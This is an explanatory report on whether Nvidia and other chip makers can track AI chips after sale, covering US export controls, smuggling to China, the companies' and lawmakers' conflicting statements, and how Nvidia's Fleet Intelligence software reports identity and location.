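# Can chip makers tell where an AI chip is after it is sold?

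## What it means to know where a chip is

An AI chip is a processor built for training and running AI models. The chips in this dispute are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) that the California company Nvidia designs for data centres. Since 2022 the US government has restricted which of these chips companies may export to China and some other countries, and Presidents Biden and Trump each tightened the limits, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025).

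The aim is to limit what adversaries can do with AI in war and surveillance. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) explain why hardware is easier to control than the other ingredients of AI. Anyone can copy data and algorithms and send them round the world, but a chip is a physical object that only one party can have at a time. Few companies can produce one. Nvidia designs the chips, TSMC in Taiwan fabricates them, and a small group of firms such as the Dutch company ASML supplies the machinery. In 2023 high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced, so a rule can target them without affecting ordinary electronics.

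A control on a physical object works only while the object stays in a permitted place. A server that a company in Malaysia buys lawfully can be shipped to Shenzhen a month later, a practice usually called diversion, and nothing about the original sale will look wrong. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, treats it as indisputable that diverted chips are reaching China but concedes that the volume is unknown. Public records give a minimum at best. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, reviewed six months of government records and counted only the chips that documents named explicitly; it thinks the true figure is almost certainly higher. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) quotes Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, acknowledging to senators on 3 December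 2026 that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it".

The controls allow some sales to China. In its accounts for the quarter to 26 April 2026, Nvidia reports that since February the US government has licensed it to ship small amounts of the H200, one of its older data-centre GPUs, to specific customers there. Each H200 must first be inspected in the United States, and incurs a 25% tariff when it enters the country. Nvidia had earned nothing from the scheme by the end of that quarter. A GPU in Shanghai could in principle be there lawfully, so an investigator who finds one has to find out which model it is and who holds the licence.

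### One GPU, from the factory to its second owner

After TSMC finishes a GPU, Nvidia sells it to what it calls a direct customer, which may be a board maker, a distributor, a systems integrator, a large cloud company or a server manufacturer. This is when Nvidia knows best where the chip is, because it has to know whom it is billing. Nvidia also has few big buyers. Three direct customers accounted for 54% of its revenue in the quarter to April 2026.

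If the buyer is a server manufacturer, the chip is next sold inside a computer. Huang told the senators that computer makers combine the chips with other companies' components and supply the finished systems to data centres and cloud providers, according to ANI's *Computers Being Smuggled With Our Chips* (2026). The manufacturer sells the server and can record which GPU went into it and who ordered it. Nvidia is one of several companies that supply the parts.

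Nvidia's published accounts give some idea of how much it knows about where its chips end up. It reports revenue by the location of the direct customer's headquarters, and warns that the end customer and the shipping address may be somewhere else. In Nvidia's *Segment Information* for the year to January 2026, customers with headquarters in Taiwan account for $42.3 billion. The company estimates that 76% of the data-centre part of that revenue came from end customers in the United States and Europe. The rest, at most about $10 billion, came from end customers elsewhere. That figure does not measure diversion, since many lawful buyers are in Asia and the Middle East. The estimate does show that Nvidia forms a view about who its end customers are, which it says it bases on purchase orders, product specifications, internal sales data and other sources. The accounts do not give the locations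 of individual chips, but they are written for investors, and sales and support staff may well know things that are not in them.

The server then goes to a distributor, and perhaps from there to a reseller. Each holds an invoice naming the next buyer, and a freight company holds a waybill with a destination on it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, requires exporters to trace end users down this chain and has published red flags for resellers and distributors. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that gaps in enforcement remain. The remedies proposed in *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, by CSIS, another Washington think tank, suggest what some of those gaps are. The report recommends certifying distributors, tagging shipments at the point of sale and replacing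 paper waybills with digital ones to reduce forgery. It would also require freight companies to tell BIS when a shipment fails to arrive on time, presumably because BIS does not hear about every missing shipment now.

The server then reaches an operator, the company that will run it. This is often a neocloud, a cloud company whose main business is renting out AI chips. The operator knows which rack the server is in because its technicians have to find it when a fan fails. The operator therefore has the best location record in the supply chain, but also the most to hide if something is wrong. An ordinary sale includes no process for sending that record back up the supply chain to the chip maker. Nvidia said at the end of November 2026 that it would require non-US neoclouds to use its Fleet Intelligence software to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, according to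 IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

Three years later, the operator wants newer hardware and sells the server. The second owner may be in another country and may never have dealt with Nvidia. The seller has a record of the sale, but nobody else may have one. The think tank CNAS (2025) has proposed that BIS require notification of exports, re-exports and changes of ownership of controlled chips, which would make the chips much easier to follow. CSET's researchers want a single body, whether BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party, to be responsible for knowing where each chip is meant to be, however many times it changes hands. Without a record of a chip's intended location, even a perfect reading of its position is hard to use, because there is nothing to compare it with.

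BIS is poorly equipped to reconstruct all this afterwards. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a trail across many countries and companies, and an agency with very few resources to follow it. Tim Fist, a former engineer at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told Reuters in 2025 that BIS had "no idea" which chips to investigate first once they had gone overseas. Huang told the Senate that the supply chain is too complicated to track, according to AP's *Jensen Huang concedes that Nvidia chips have been smuggled* (2026). That seems true of the paper trail, but the GPU itself is another possible source of information, because it is a computer, usually on a network, that can send and receive messages.

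### Four things that go by the name of tracking

People use "tracking" for four different things: collecting reports of a chip's faults, identifying the chip by its serial number, checking that it is still in the country where it is supposed to be, and disabling it.

The fault codes correspond to telemetry, the data a machine reports about itself, such as its temperature, power draw, errors and how busy it is. Operators collect it to keep their equipment running. None of these readings shows where the machine is, because a GPU can run at 70 degrees and 90% utilisation anywhere with decent cooling.

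Attestation is a cryptographic proof of identity. The chip contains a secret key and uses it to sign its reply to a challenge. Anyone who checks the signature can be confident about which chip replied and what firmware it is running. The signature does not show where the chip is, because it would be equally valid from any location.

Location verification means checking a claim about where a chip is, usually to the level of a country or region, without following it continuously. The check can be done by software or by an inspector with a list of serial numbers, and CSET's researchers weighed physical, video and mail-in inspections alongside network methods. The network method that gets the most attention measures how long a chip takes to reply to a server at a known place. Because no signal travels faster than light, the reply time limits how far away the chip can be. Writers also differ over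 whom the check is for. CSET has in mind regulators who want to determine where chips are, while O'Gara and colleagues stress the owner, who could show cheaply that the chips are still in hand. CNAS asks for less than either. It wants software that lets an owner prove that a chip is *not* in China, which the owner could do without revealing where the chip is.

A kill switch, which disables a chip remotely, can exist without a way to locate the chip, and vice versa. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, treats remote lock-down or throttling as a possible later step that would depend on new mechanisms in the chip. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist who has designed chips, also separated the two abilities in legislation he planned in 2025. One part dealt with verifying location. The other would have stopped unlicensed chips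 from booting, which Reuters described as the harder engineering problem. O'Gara and colleagues discuss a related design, in which a chip works only while it holds a valid cryptographic licence. Such a chip could stop working even if no regulator knew where it was.

US authorities have also hidden physical location trackers in some shipments of servers from manufacturers such as Dell and Super Micro, according to *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*, an August 2025 Reuters story in The Nation Thailand. Investigators have long used such devices for controlled goods like aircraft parts. The trackers use neither telemetry nor attestation. They locate only the package, so anyone who finds the tracker can leave it behind and take the server. They also reveal very little about the vendor's own abilities, since the government did the tracking.

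### Five questions in one

Reuters reported in 2025 that Nvidia had publicly claimed it could not track its products after sale. In the same story, Foster said that the technology to do so was readily available and that much of it was already in Nvidia's chips. These statements may contradict each other, but they could both be true if Nvidia meant what it knew at the time and Foster meant what Nvidia could build. "Can the vendor track it?" combines at least five questions, and evidence that settles one may not help answer another.

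1. Does the vendor know today where its chips are? This concerns records and data that the company already has. Sales files, support logs and sworn testimony bear on it. A laboratory demonstration of a new technique does not.

2. Could the vendor find out, by software alone, for operators who agree? Here the operator installs the program, leaves the network connection open and wants the check to succeed, perhaps to satisfy an auditor. The difficulties are those of any software product: whether it works on the hardware, what it costs to run, what private information it exposes.

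3. Could the vendor find out for owners who resist? A smuggler can block the software, falsify its reports or unplug the machine from the internet. IAPS insists that a method has to be secure against people with a strong motive to supply false locations, which is a far stiffer test than accuracy among friends. "Find out" is also ambiguous here. Learning that a chip is in Shenzhen is one result, and learning that a chip has failed to prove it is in Malaysia is another. Fist had the weaker result in mind when he told Reuters that location checks would let BIS sort chips into those very likely not smuggled and those that "warrant further investigation".

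4. Does the answer hold for chips already sold? A software update can reach old hardware if the owner installs it. A new circuit cannot, and O'Gara and colleagues point to the long lead time between a change in chip design and commercial production. The existing stock is enormous. By the figures in Nvidia's segment note, the company sold about $265 billion of data-centre computing products in the two years to January 2026. A mechanism that only works in the next generation leaves all of those out.

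5. How precisely? Fist expected timing methods to give a general, country-level location. For a chip that is supposed to be in Germany that would be ample. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese border, and a margin of error that hardly matters in Frankfurt could make a result there worthless. An inspector who wants to knock on a door needs a building, and no export rule written in terms of countries will supply one.

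The answers can be very different. A chip maker might not know where its chips are today, but be able to learn within months what country each chip is in if the customer cooperates, and still be unable to find any chip that a competent smuggler has taken offline.

### Where a chip is and who is using it

Even a vendor that could answer all five questions favourably would not know who was using its chips, because the user of a GPU need not be in the same country as the GPU. Cloud customers send their work and receive the results over the internet, which is the normal way to use an AI chip. Nvidia estimates that one unnamed AI research company contributed a meaningful share of Nvidia's revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers.

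The same arrangement let Chinese companies rent time abroad on cutting-edge Nvidia processors they could not legally buy, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains in reporting a US rule against the practice. Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, opened the December hearing by listing chip smuggling, third-country intermediaries and remote access as separate ways around the controls (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). He cited reports of Chinese developers using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

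A GPU in a Malaysian data centre can be rented to a developer in Beijing and still be at the location recorded in its paperwork. It would pass an accurate location check, whether the check was for the country or the building. The operator's customer accounts might show who was renting it, if the customer gave a true name. O'Gara and colleagues treat reports on what a chip is computing as a separate mechanism from location verification. Such reports raise a more serious privacy problem because they would reveal information about the work of the operator's customers.

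## What chip companies have said, and who has disputed it

In May 2025 Nvidia's position was that it could not track its chips after selling them. In December 2026 its chief executive told the Senate that the company had software to help catch smugglers. The statements made in between vary widely in how reliable they are as evidence. Some are known only from a reporter's paraphrase, and one is a congressman's memory of private conversations. Several seem to contradict each other but address different questions.

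### A claim without a quotation

The argument began with a remark by Nvidia that is available only in paraphrase. On 5 May 2025 Reuters wrote that Nvidia "has publicly claimed it cannot track its products after they are sold". Nvidia declined to comment for the story, so "cannot" is Reuters's word for something the company had said earlier. "Cannot" could mean that Nvidia kept no record of where its chips were, or that nobody could build a chip that reports its location.

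Foster disputed only the second meaning. The independent technical experts Reuters interviewed agreed with him that the technology was readily available. Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, said that it "already exists". The best example in the story was Google, which already tracks the location of its own AI chips in its data centres for security, according to two people with direct knowledge of its operations. Google did not respond to Reuters. The example is good evidence that the engineering works when one company designs the chip, owns it and runs the building, but Nvidia sells most of the chips it designs. The example also doesn't show whether tracking would work against smugglers, because nobody at Google has a reason to mislead the company about where a chip is.

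Foster was more careful than Moolenaar, saying only that "much of" the technology was in the chips. He also told Reuters in early May 2025 that the time had come for "more detailed discussions with the actual chip and module providers" about how they would implement it. He had apparently not yet had those discussions, which helps date the private assurances he described 18 months later.

### "No evidence of any AI chip diversion"

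Later that month reporters asked Huang whether the chips were reaching China. "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion," he said, as quoted in Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO's smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026). He added that a Grace Blackwell system, then Nvidia's newest, weighs nearly two tons and that nobody was going to carry one off in a backpack. In other remarks that year he said that countries and companies knew diversion was forbidden and wanted to keep buying, "and so they monitor themselves very carefully".

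Huang's "no evidence" claim was wrong as a description of the public record when he made it. Reuters had already reported that it and other news organisations had documented chips flowing into China, and that prosecutors in Singapore had charged three people with fraud over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. Huang may have meant that Nvidia itself had found nothing. But if Nvidia really could not track its products, it would have found nothing whether or not smugglers were at work, so its lack of evidence would be little reason to think there was no smuggling. Huang said he was confident because buyers police themselves, but this relies on the word of the people with the most reason to hide smuggling.

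The point about weight is also weak, because a cargo ship can easily carry two tons. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three men tied to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of AI servers into China. Reuters reported that, within days, Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to investigate whether Huang's remarks had misled officials who were deciding on Nvidia's export licences. Their letter does not show that any official relied on what Huang told reporters.

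A more generous explanation is that Nvidia did not know because it had never needed to. Caro (2026) argues in *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, an opinion piece in Fortune, that the company grew by selling to everyone, without having to care which customers succeeded or where the hardware ended up. The main example is Singapore, where Nvidia billed customers for $23.7 billion in its 2025 fiscal year, 18% of its revenue, while shipments there came to less than 2%. Nvidia explained that customers used Singapore to centralise their invoices and that the products were "almost always shipped elsewhere".

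Caro takes this to mean that Nvidia reported revenue by where customers were billed, not by where the chips went. That is a fair reading of the revenue figures, but Nvidia could report that under 2% went to Singapore only because it had records of where it shipped its products. It knew the first delivery address of a great deal of hardware, so "cannot track" can only have referred to what happened after that delivery.

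### The Chinese summons

In late July 2025 Nvidia faced the opposite accusation. The Chinese authorities summoned its representatives to discuss American plans for location tracking and alleged security risks in the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025). The H20 is a data-centre GPU that Washington had recently cleared for export to China. The regulators were concerned that the chip might have a "tracking and positioning" capability, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*.

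Beijing seems to have taken its case from the American debate. A reader commenting on *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025), a post by the security expert Bruce Schneier, quotes the charge that US AI experts had "revealed that Nvidia's computing chips have location tracking" and could shut the technology down remotely. In Washington, Foster and others had been saying that most of the necessary technology was in the chips and that someone should finish developing it. The Chinese accusation treated it as already finished. Another reader asked how remote shutdown would work when a GPU sits inside a computer and does not handle the networking. That is a reasonable objection to a secret remote control, but a much weaker one to software that the owner installs on the computer, which can use the computer's own connection.

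Nvidia replied in August with a blog post in English and Chinese. It wrote that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). A backdoor is a hidden way into a system. The company argued that such features would give hackers an opening and that there was no such thing as a good secret backdoor. It also denied putting spyware in its chips. It urged US policymakers to drop proposals for tracking or disabling features in the hardware, which it called a "gift to hackers and hostile actors", according to Tom's Hardware.

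In the post, Nvidia denied that its chips contained secret backdoors and said that nobody should build them in. It did not rule out an open, optional program that reports a chip's location, and it wrote that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". People have read the post more broadly, as a denial that Nvidia could locate its chips.

Nvidia's denial that its chips contain a secret beacon, if true, matters most for finding a chip that someone is hiding, because such a beacon would be the easiest way to find it. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology policy director, gave the denial some indirect support the same week when he told Bloomberg that there was discussion of "the types of software or physical changes you could make" to improve location tracking. Officials who believed that a secret beacon was already working would have had less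 reason to discuss such changes. The remark is weak evidence, since an official who knew of a secret beacon would be unlikely to mention it to a reporter.

### Nvidia builds it, and its trade association objects

In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built location verification technology that could indicate which country a chip was operating in. Early versions of the story, such as The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, cite people familiar with the matter, while a later version, Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*, includes confirmation from Nvidia. The company had been demonstrating the feature privately for some months but had not yet released it. Installation would be optional for customers. According to a reprint in Vietnam Star, Nvidia told CNBC "There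 is no kill switch" and said that neither it nor anyone else could use the software to disable a chip.

The more natural reading of "cannot track", for a company talking about its own records, is that Nvidia had no tracking system running in May, which may well have been accurate. If Nvidia meant that no technique would work, its own engineers disproved that within seven months, at least for customers who cooperate. Anyone who took "cannot" that spring to mean that the capability was far off would have been misled.

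The December announcement does not contradict the August blog post, because Nvidia disclosed what the software did and customers could choose not to install it. But Nvidia would not discuss whether the tool could prevent smuggling. It confirmed only that software could indicate which country a machine was in if the customer agreed to run it.

Three months later the Semiconductor Industry Association, the US chip makers' trade body, whose members include Nvidia, came out against the Chip Security Act. In March 2026 the association wrote that the act's tracking mandates were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible* (2026) takes the quote from MIT Technology Review.

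The industry had set out its reasons in an earlier letter from several technology and semiconductor trade associations. They said that the technology was untested, needed years of further review, and had to be "validated at a global deployment scale" before any requirement took effect. They also said that many data centres are "air-gapped", meaning that operators keep them off outside networks. *The Chip Security Act*, a rebuttal by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, answers the letter point by point. Another trade group, the Information Technology Industry Council, said that tracking could make US chip companies less competitive, an objection that concerns competitiveness rather than whether tracking is possible.

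The Action Fund calls the demand for testing a Catch-22 because the associations oppose deployment and then cite the lack of deployment as evidence that the technology will not work. This objection has some merit, but a large voluntary trial would also produce the missing evidence, without a law. "Untested at scale" was a fair description of Nvidia's product in March 2026, three months after the company announced it. The description is less fair now, because by the end of November the tool covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*.

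The air-gap objection is physically correct, because a server cannot exchange timed messages with a machine that has no connection to it. It is a weaker objection to the bill, which the Action Fund says would accept on-site audits for air-gapped sites.

Nvidia's trade association called tracking "potentially infeasible" after Nvidia had built a version of it. The two are strictly consistent, because the association was judging a legal mandate on every company that makes the covered chips, while Nvidia had built an optional feature for its own customers. The word "potentially" also makes the claim almost impossible to refute. The association's letter is much weaker evidence about Nvidia's engineering than Nvidia's own announcement. It is better evidence that chip makers as a group did not want the obligation.

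The public argument is almost entirely about Nvidia. AMD and Intel also sell AI chips, and Gamers Nexus, a hardware review outlet, includes both in its timeline of export controls and chip smuggling. Neither appears to have said publicly whether it can locate its chips after sale. Both belong to the association, so its letter is the closest thing to a position from either. It is unclear whether they could do what Nvidia has done.

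### Foster's account

In an interview published by MIT Technology Review on 12 November 2026, Foster said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could technically implement the Chip Security Act's location requirements. "They never put anything in writing," he said, but when technical safeguards came up, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". According to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), the magazine said this went further than anything Nvidia had said publicly. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

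It is not clear that Nvidia directly contradicted itself, because its public denials and private claims may not have been about the same capability or made at the same time.

The conversations have no published date. Foster told Reuters in May 2025 that it was time for detailed discussions with chip providers, which suggests that the conversations took place after Nvidia had made its public claim. If they took place after December 2025, Nvidia was privately conceding something it had already largely announced. The conversations would be far more damaging if they took place earlier, such as in early 2025.

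It is also unclear what capability the statement referred to. According to Newsroom America, the bill as drafted would accept facility inspections, company attestations (signed statements, not the cryptographic kind) or location signals from the chip. A company could truthfully say "of course we can do this" about a requirement it could meet by sending an inspector, or about software for willing customers. Nothing in Foster's account suggests that Nvidia claimed it could find a GPU whose owner has cut it off from the network.

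This account rests on the recollection of one man, Foster, who is a cosponsor of the bill. He told the magazine that he would introduce stricter legislation the following year, requiring an advanced GPU to have a valid licence to operate, and he predicted "a lot of political pressure" on the companies. He gave the interview on the day Nvidia disclosed Huang's resignation, which turned out to be brief. Nvidia did not respond that day, but this could have many causes and should not count as confirmation.

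On the other hand, Foster has designed chips himself, so he is less likely than most members of Congress to have misunderstood an engineer. He also volunteered that nothing was in writing and that he had not asked why the company was not adopting the tools voluntarily if it could. If he had invented the company's admission, he probably would have told a more convincing story.

The account also fits what Nvidia had already built. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which is campaigning for the bill, quotes Nvidia in its rebuttal as having said that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop". The quotation is too short to show what Nvidia was answering, but if it is accurate, the private conversations were closer to the company's known position than the magazine supposed. Foster is probably right that Nvidia told him it could comply. The main thing he adds to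 the December announcement is that Nvidia's people talked about complying as easy.

### What Huang told the Senate

Nobody at Nvidia had answered these questions in a public hearing until December 2026. In June, Huang declined Warren's invitation to testify about sales to China and offered lawmakers a tour of Nvidia's headquarters, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang won't testify before the Senate on Nvidia's China chip sales*. He appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. Three days earlier, Nvidia had made its location software compulsory for some foreign customers, which Bloomberg's reporters called a shift from its past opposition to tighter controls.

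The clearest change was in what Nvidia said the software was for. When MIT Technology Review asked in October whether Fleet Intelligence could be used to prevent smuggling, Nvidia declined to answer directly. It sent a statement that governments and the media had found only "insignificant diversion", "a drop in the bucket" next to the computing power China already had, as Bot Mutiny reports. Two months later, the software is unlikely to have changed much, but Huang said in his written evidence, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), that Nvidia had developed and deployed it "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling".

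Huang's account of the smuggling also changed. In May 2025 he said there was no evidence of diversion, and in October 2026 Nvidia called it "insignificant". He later acknowledged with regret that smuggling was happening, but said it occurred well away from Nvidia. He told the senators that the supply chain was "complicated and vast" and that "along the path there are sources of leakages", according to the partial transcript by Decoding Fox News (2026), *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony*. CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal* reports that he had "great confidence" that Nvidia's own customers did not send chips to China.

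When Senator Andy Kim asked about the companies that rent computing power from Nvidia's customers, Huang said they were hard to identify "because obviously they're not my customers". Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, record him calling knowing one's end users a real problem "for the world, for us". Huang also said that some customers and countries might not accept the location software. How much Nvidia can learn from the software therefore depends on how many operators agree to use it.

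When Senator Chris Van Hollen asked about Megaspeed, a Singapore customer that investigators suspect of diversion, Huang said that Nvidia visits sites and compares the inventory in the data centre with what it shipped. Nvidia can do this with shipping records and people to count the machines, without new technology. Its claim that it "cannot track its products after they are sold" was therefore too strong for the sites it chose to visit, unless the visits began only after it made the claim.

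In the same answer, Huang said that Nvidia was learning about companies affiliated with Megaspeed "through media reports, just as you are", according to the second part of the Decoding Fox News transcript. Inspectors can count only the chips at addresses they know about, so their count can leave out a lot. Huang's belief that Megaspeed was not diverting chips also carries less weight than another executive's might, because he had had a personal relationship with the woman who ran it.

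Some of the written testimony is very carefully worded. Huang stated his belief that Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer that "it believed was diverting or would divert" them to China. He was describing his belief about what Nvidia believed, so the statement would be true whether the company investigated every customer thoroughly and found nothing or asked few questions and so had no suspicions. Warren told the hearing that Huang had lied about smuggling, which is more than the quotations can establish. They show that he said something false in May 2025, but not what he or his staff knew at the time.

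Internal records could show that, but as of the hearing nobody outside the company seems to have gone through them. Huang told Warren that, to his knowledge, no law enforcement body had asked him to preserve or hand over records. A Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia, which is reassuring only to the extent that someone has looked for evidence. According to Hendrix, Scott said in his opening statement that he would demand that Nvidia preserve every relevant document.

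### Who gains from which answer

For most of this period Nvidia had strong reasons to play down its ability to track its chips. Sales in China came to $17 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, 13% of the company's total. The summons over the H20 showed that talk of tracking could hurt that business. Chinese regulators could act without finding a tracker in the chip, because American politicians kept saying that one was nearly there. Any public confirmation from Nvidia that it could track chips would have helped Beijing argue that Chinese companies should buy elsewhere.

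The law gives chip companies another reason to avoid tracking. Export offences often depend on what the seller knew, and a vendor that receives location data may learn something it has to act on. The Action Fund says that under the Chip Security Act companies would have to notify the authorities if they obtained credible evidence of diversion. Ignorance is a limited defence, however, because the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces, define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability, and allow the government to infer it from wilful avoidance of facts. A company's lawyers might therefore prefer that it never build a tracking system, but they could not safely advise it to ignore a warning.

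Chip makers also earn money from chips that are later smuggled. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, as saying that companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because "it's profitable". By CNAS's median estimate, which the Action Fund repeats, smugglers took 140,000 chips into China in 2024. The Action Fund puts their value at between $5 billion and $7 billion, or roughly 4 or 5% of Nvidia's revenue for about the same year. That is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's description of "insignificant", although Nvidia was comparing the smuggled chips with China's total computing power and not with its own sales. The sum is noticeable, but much smaller than the lawful Chinese business Nvidia stood to lose if Beijing decided that its chips were bugged.

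By late 2026 Nvidia's incentives had largely reversed. Its chief executive faced hostile senators from both parties, and Congress was considering three chip-security bills for inclusion in the annual defence bill. Nvidia now stood to gain by showing that it already had a tool and was using it, partly because a voluntary programme makes a compulsory one look less necessary. Its 2026 claim that the software helps to detect and prevent smuggling is therefore open to similar doubt as its "cannot" in 2025, which was also convenient. At the end of November the company said that it had "confidence in Congress" to decide which chips could go to countries of concern, and it backed putting the rules on remote access into law. Stanciuc does not report that it backed a law on location.

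Lawmakers and campaigners who want a mandate have the opposite bias. They benefit if it sounds easy, and they will not have to write the software or explain a failed check to a customer. The bill Foster described in May 2025 would have given the Commerce Department six months to come up with the rules. In its rebuttal to a letter from the industry's associations, the Action Fund exaggerates what the industry has conceded. It describes Nvidia's reported phrase "technically feasible to develop" as Nvidia admitting feasibility, then concludes that "industry concedes feasibility", though the associations' letter did not concede this. The Action Fund also says that adding location checks would need "minimal technical change". That may be true of the code, but it leaves out the work of making the result trustworthy when the chip's owner is lying.

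Either side could be right despite its bias, but the bias is a reason to give most weight to statements that go against the speaker's interests. By that standard, the best evidence is Nvidia's confirmation in December 2025 that it had built location verification, which came in the same week that Trump said he would allow exports of the H200 to China. Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025) reports that foreign policy experts already doubted whether Beijing would let Chinese companies buy the chip. This was a bad time for Nvidia to tell Chinese customers that its software could indicate which country a chip was in.

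## What vendor software already reports

A data-centre GPU is monitored constantly, because a chip that overheats or fails unnoticed costs its operator a lot of money. Sensors measure temperature and power draw. Counters track processor use, clock speed, memory use and the amount of data crossing the links to neighbouring GPUs. When something goes wrong, the driver logs a numbered fault code called an Xid error.

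Nvidia's monitoring service also records the identity of each chip. Its documentation page *Get detailed node information* describes the record kept for each server, which lists every GPU's serial number, a separate unique identifier, the firmware version and the serial number of the chassis that holds the GPU. These fields are the most useful for export control because an investigator can match a serial number, unlike a temperature reading, to a sales record.

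Nvidia's driver reads the hardware, a library called NVML makes the readings available to other programs, and a tool called Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) gathers them for all the GPUs in a server. All of this happens on the operator's own machine. A monitoring program can then show the results on the operator's screens or write them to a file, and Nvidia's *Architecture* lists sending them anywhere else as optional. An operator can therefore hold minute-by-minute data on ten thousand GPUs while Nvidia receives none of it. This makes Nvidia's old claim that it could not track its chips easier to believe, at least as a description of the records it kept.

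### From the operator's server to Nvidia's

With Fleet Intelligence, data also goes from the operator to Nvidia. In a technical introduction published in May 2026, Nvidia describes it as a managed service, in which the customer installs a small program, the agent, on each server and Nvidia runs everything else. Nvidia does not charge for it.

The customer logs in to Nvidia's portal, downloads the agent as a Linux package and creates an enrolment token, a kind of single-purpose password. According to Nvidia's *Usage*, a guide to the agent's commands, the agent checks that the server has a supported GPU and a recent enough driver, then exchanges the token for the credentials it will use for all its later reports. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* estimates that the server will appear on the customer's dashboard within about five minutes.

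From then on, unless the customer changes the defaults listed in Nvidia's *Configuration*, the agent sends health data every minute and an inventory of the machine every hour, and has the GPU prove its identity once a day. In the notes to an April version of the agent, Nvidia (2026) put its usage at under 100 megabytes of memory and 1% of the processor. The later command guide allows up to 500 megabytes, which is still very little for a server of this class.

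In the daily attestation step, the agent collects measurements of the GPU's firmware and configuration, the GPU signs them with a key held on the device, and the agent sends them to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service. The service compares them with reference values that Nvidia generated when it built the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail. Nvidia presents this as a way to catch tampering and out-of-date software. For detecting smuggling, the signature matters more than the firmware check, because anyone can type a serial number into an unsigned report.

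The dashboard shows the customer every enrolled machine, singly or in groups, with its alerts and the result of its last integrity check. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes record that the service once showed duplicate serial numbers for the GB200, a Blackwell system. In another early version, a server could not send its first inventory if the monitoring library failed to detect even one of its GPUs. Nvidia fixed both bugs, but in the few months before it did, an auditor who treated duplicate or missing serial numbers as a sign of diversion would have suspected honest operators.

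### Where the location comes from

The record for each server includes a city, region, country, latitude and longitude, and the public internet address the server connects from. The documentation lists these fields but does not explain how Nvidia fills them in.

The best account of the method is still a Reuters story from December 2025, printed in The Standard. In it, an Nvidia official said the software would use the time delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, and that the result would be "on par with what other internet-based services can provide". EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) later described the deployed system as using telemetry and communications latency, but EconoTimes is a minor outlet and may only have been repeating the Reuters story. The released product probably works as the official described, but Nvidia's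 published documentation doesn't confirm it.

The official's comparison would also fit a method that is simpler than timing but easier to fake. Most websites estimate a visitor's location by looking up their internet address in a database, and Nvidia has that address for every enrolled machine. The lookup shows where a connection joins the public internet, which may not be where the computer is. The agent can be set to send its traffic through a proxy (an intermediary server), and many firewalled data centres need one for legitimate reasons. If Nvidia relied on the address alone, a server in one country with a proxy in another would appear to be at the proxy.

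Customers can also supply a kind of location themselves, by assigning a server to a "compute zone" when they enrol it. The user guide describes a zone as a group of machines in the same data centre, state or country. The operator chooses the label, and nothing prevents them from labelling a rack in Shenzhen "Penang". Tom's Hardware was therefore wrong to infer from the dashboard's ability to sort GPUs by zone that "the software can detect the physical location of Nvidia hardware". The separate fields for city and coordinates are much better evidence that the service determines location itself.

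The number of decimal places in a record's coordinates doesn't show how accurately the location is known. The sample record in the documentation puts a server in Baltimore and gives its position to four decimal places, which implies accuracy to about ten metres, but the point is some 27 kilometres south of the city centre. The sample is obviously made up, since it marks the server as "Verified" while also recording a failed attestation, so it doesn't test the system's accuracy. Reuters' sources spoke only of identifying the country.

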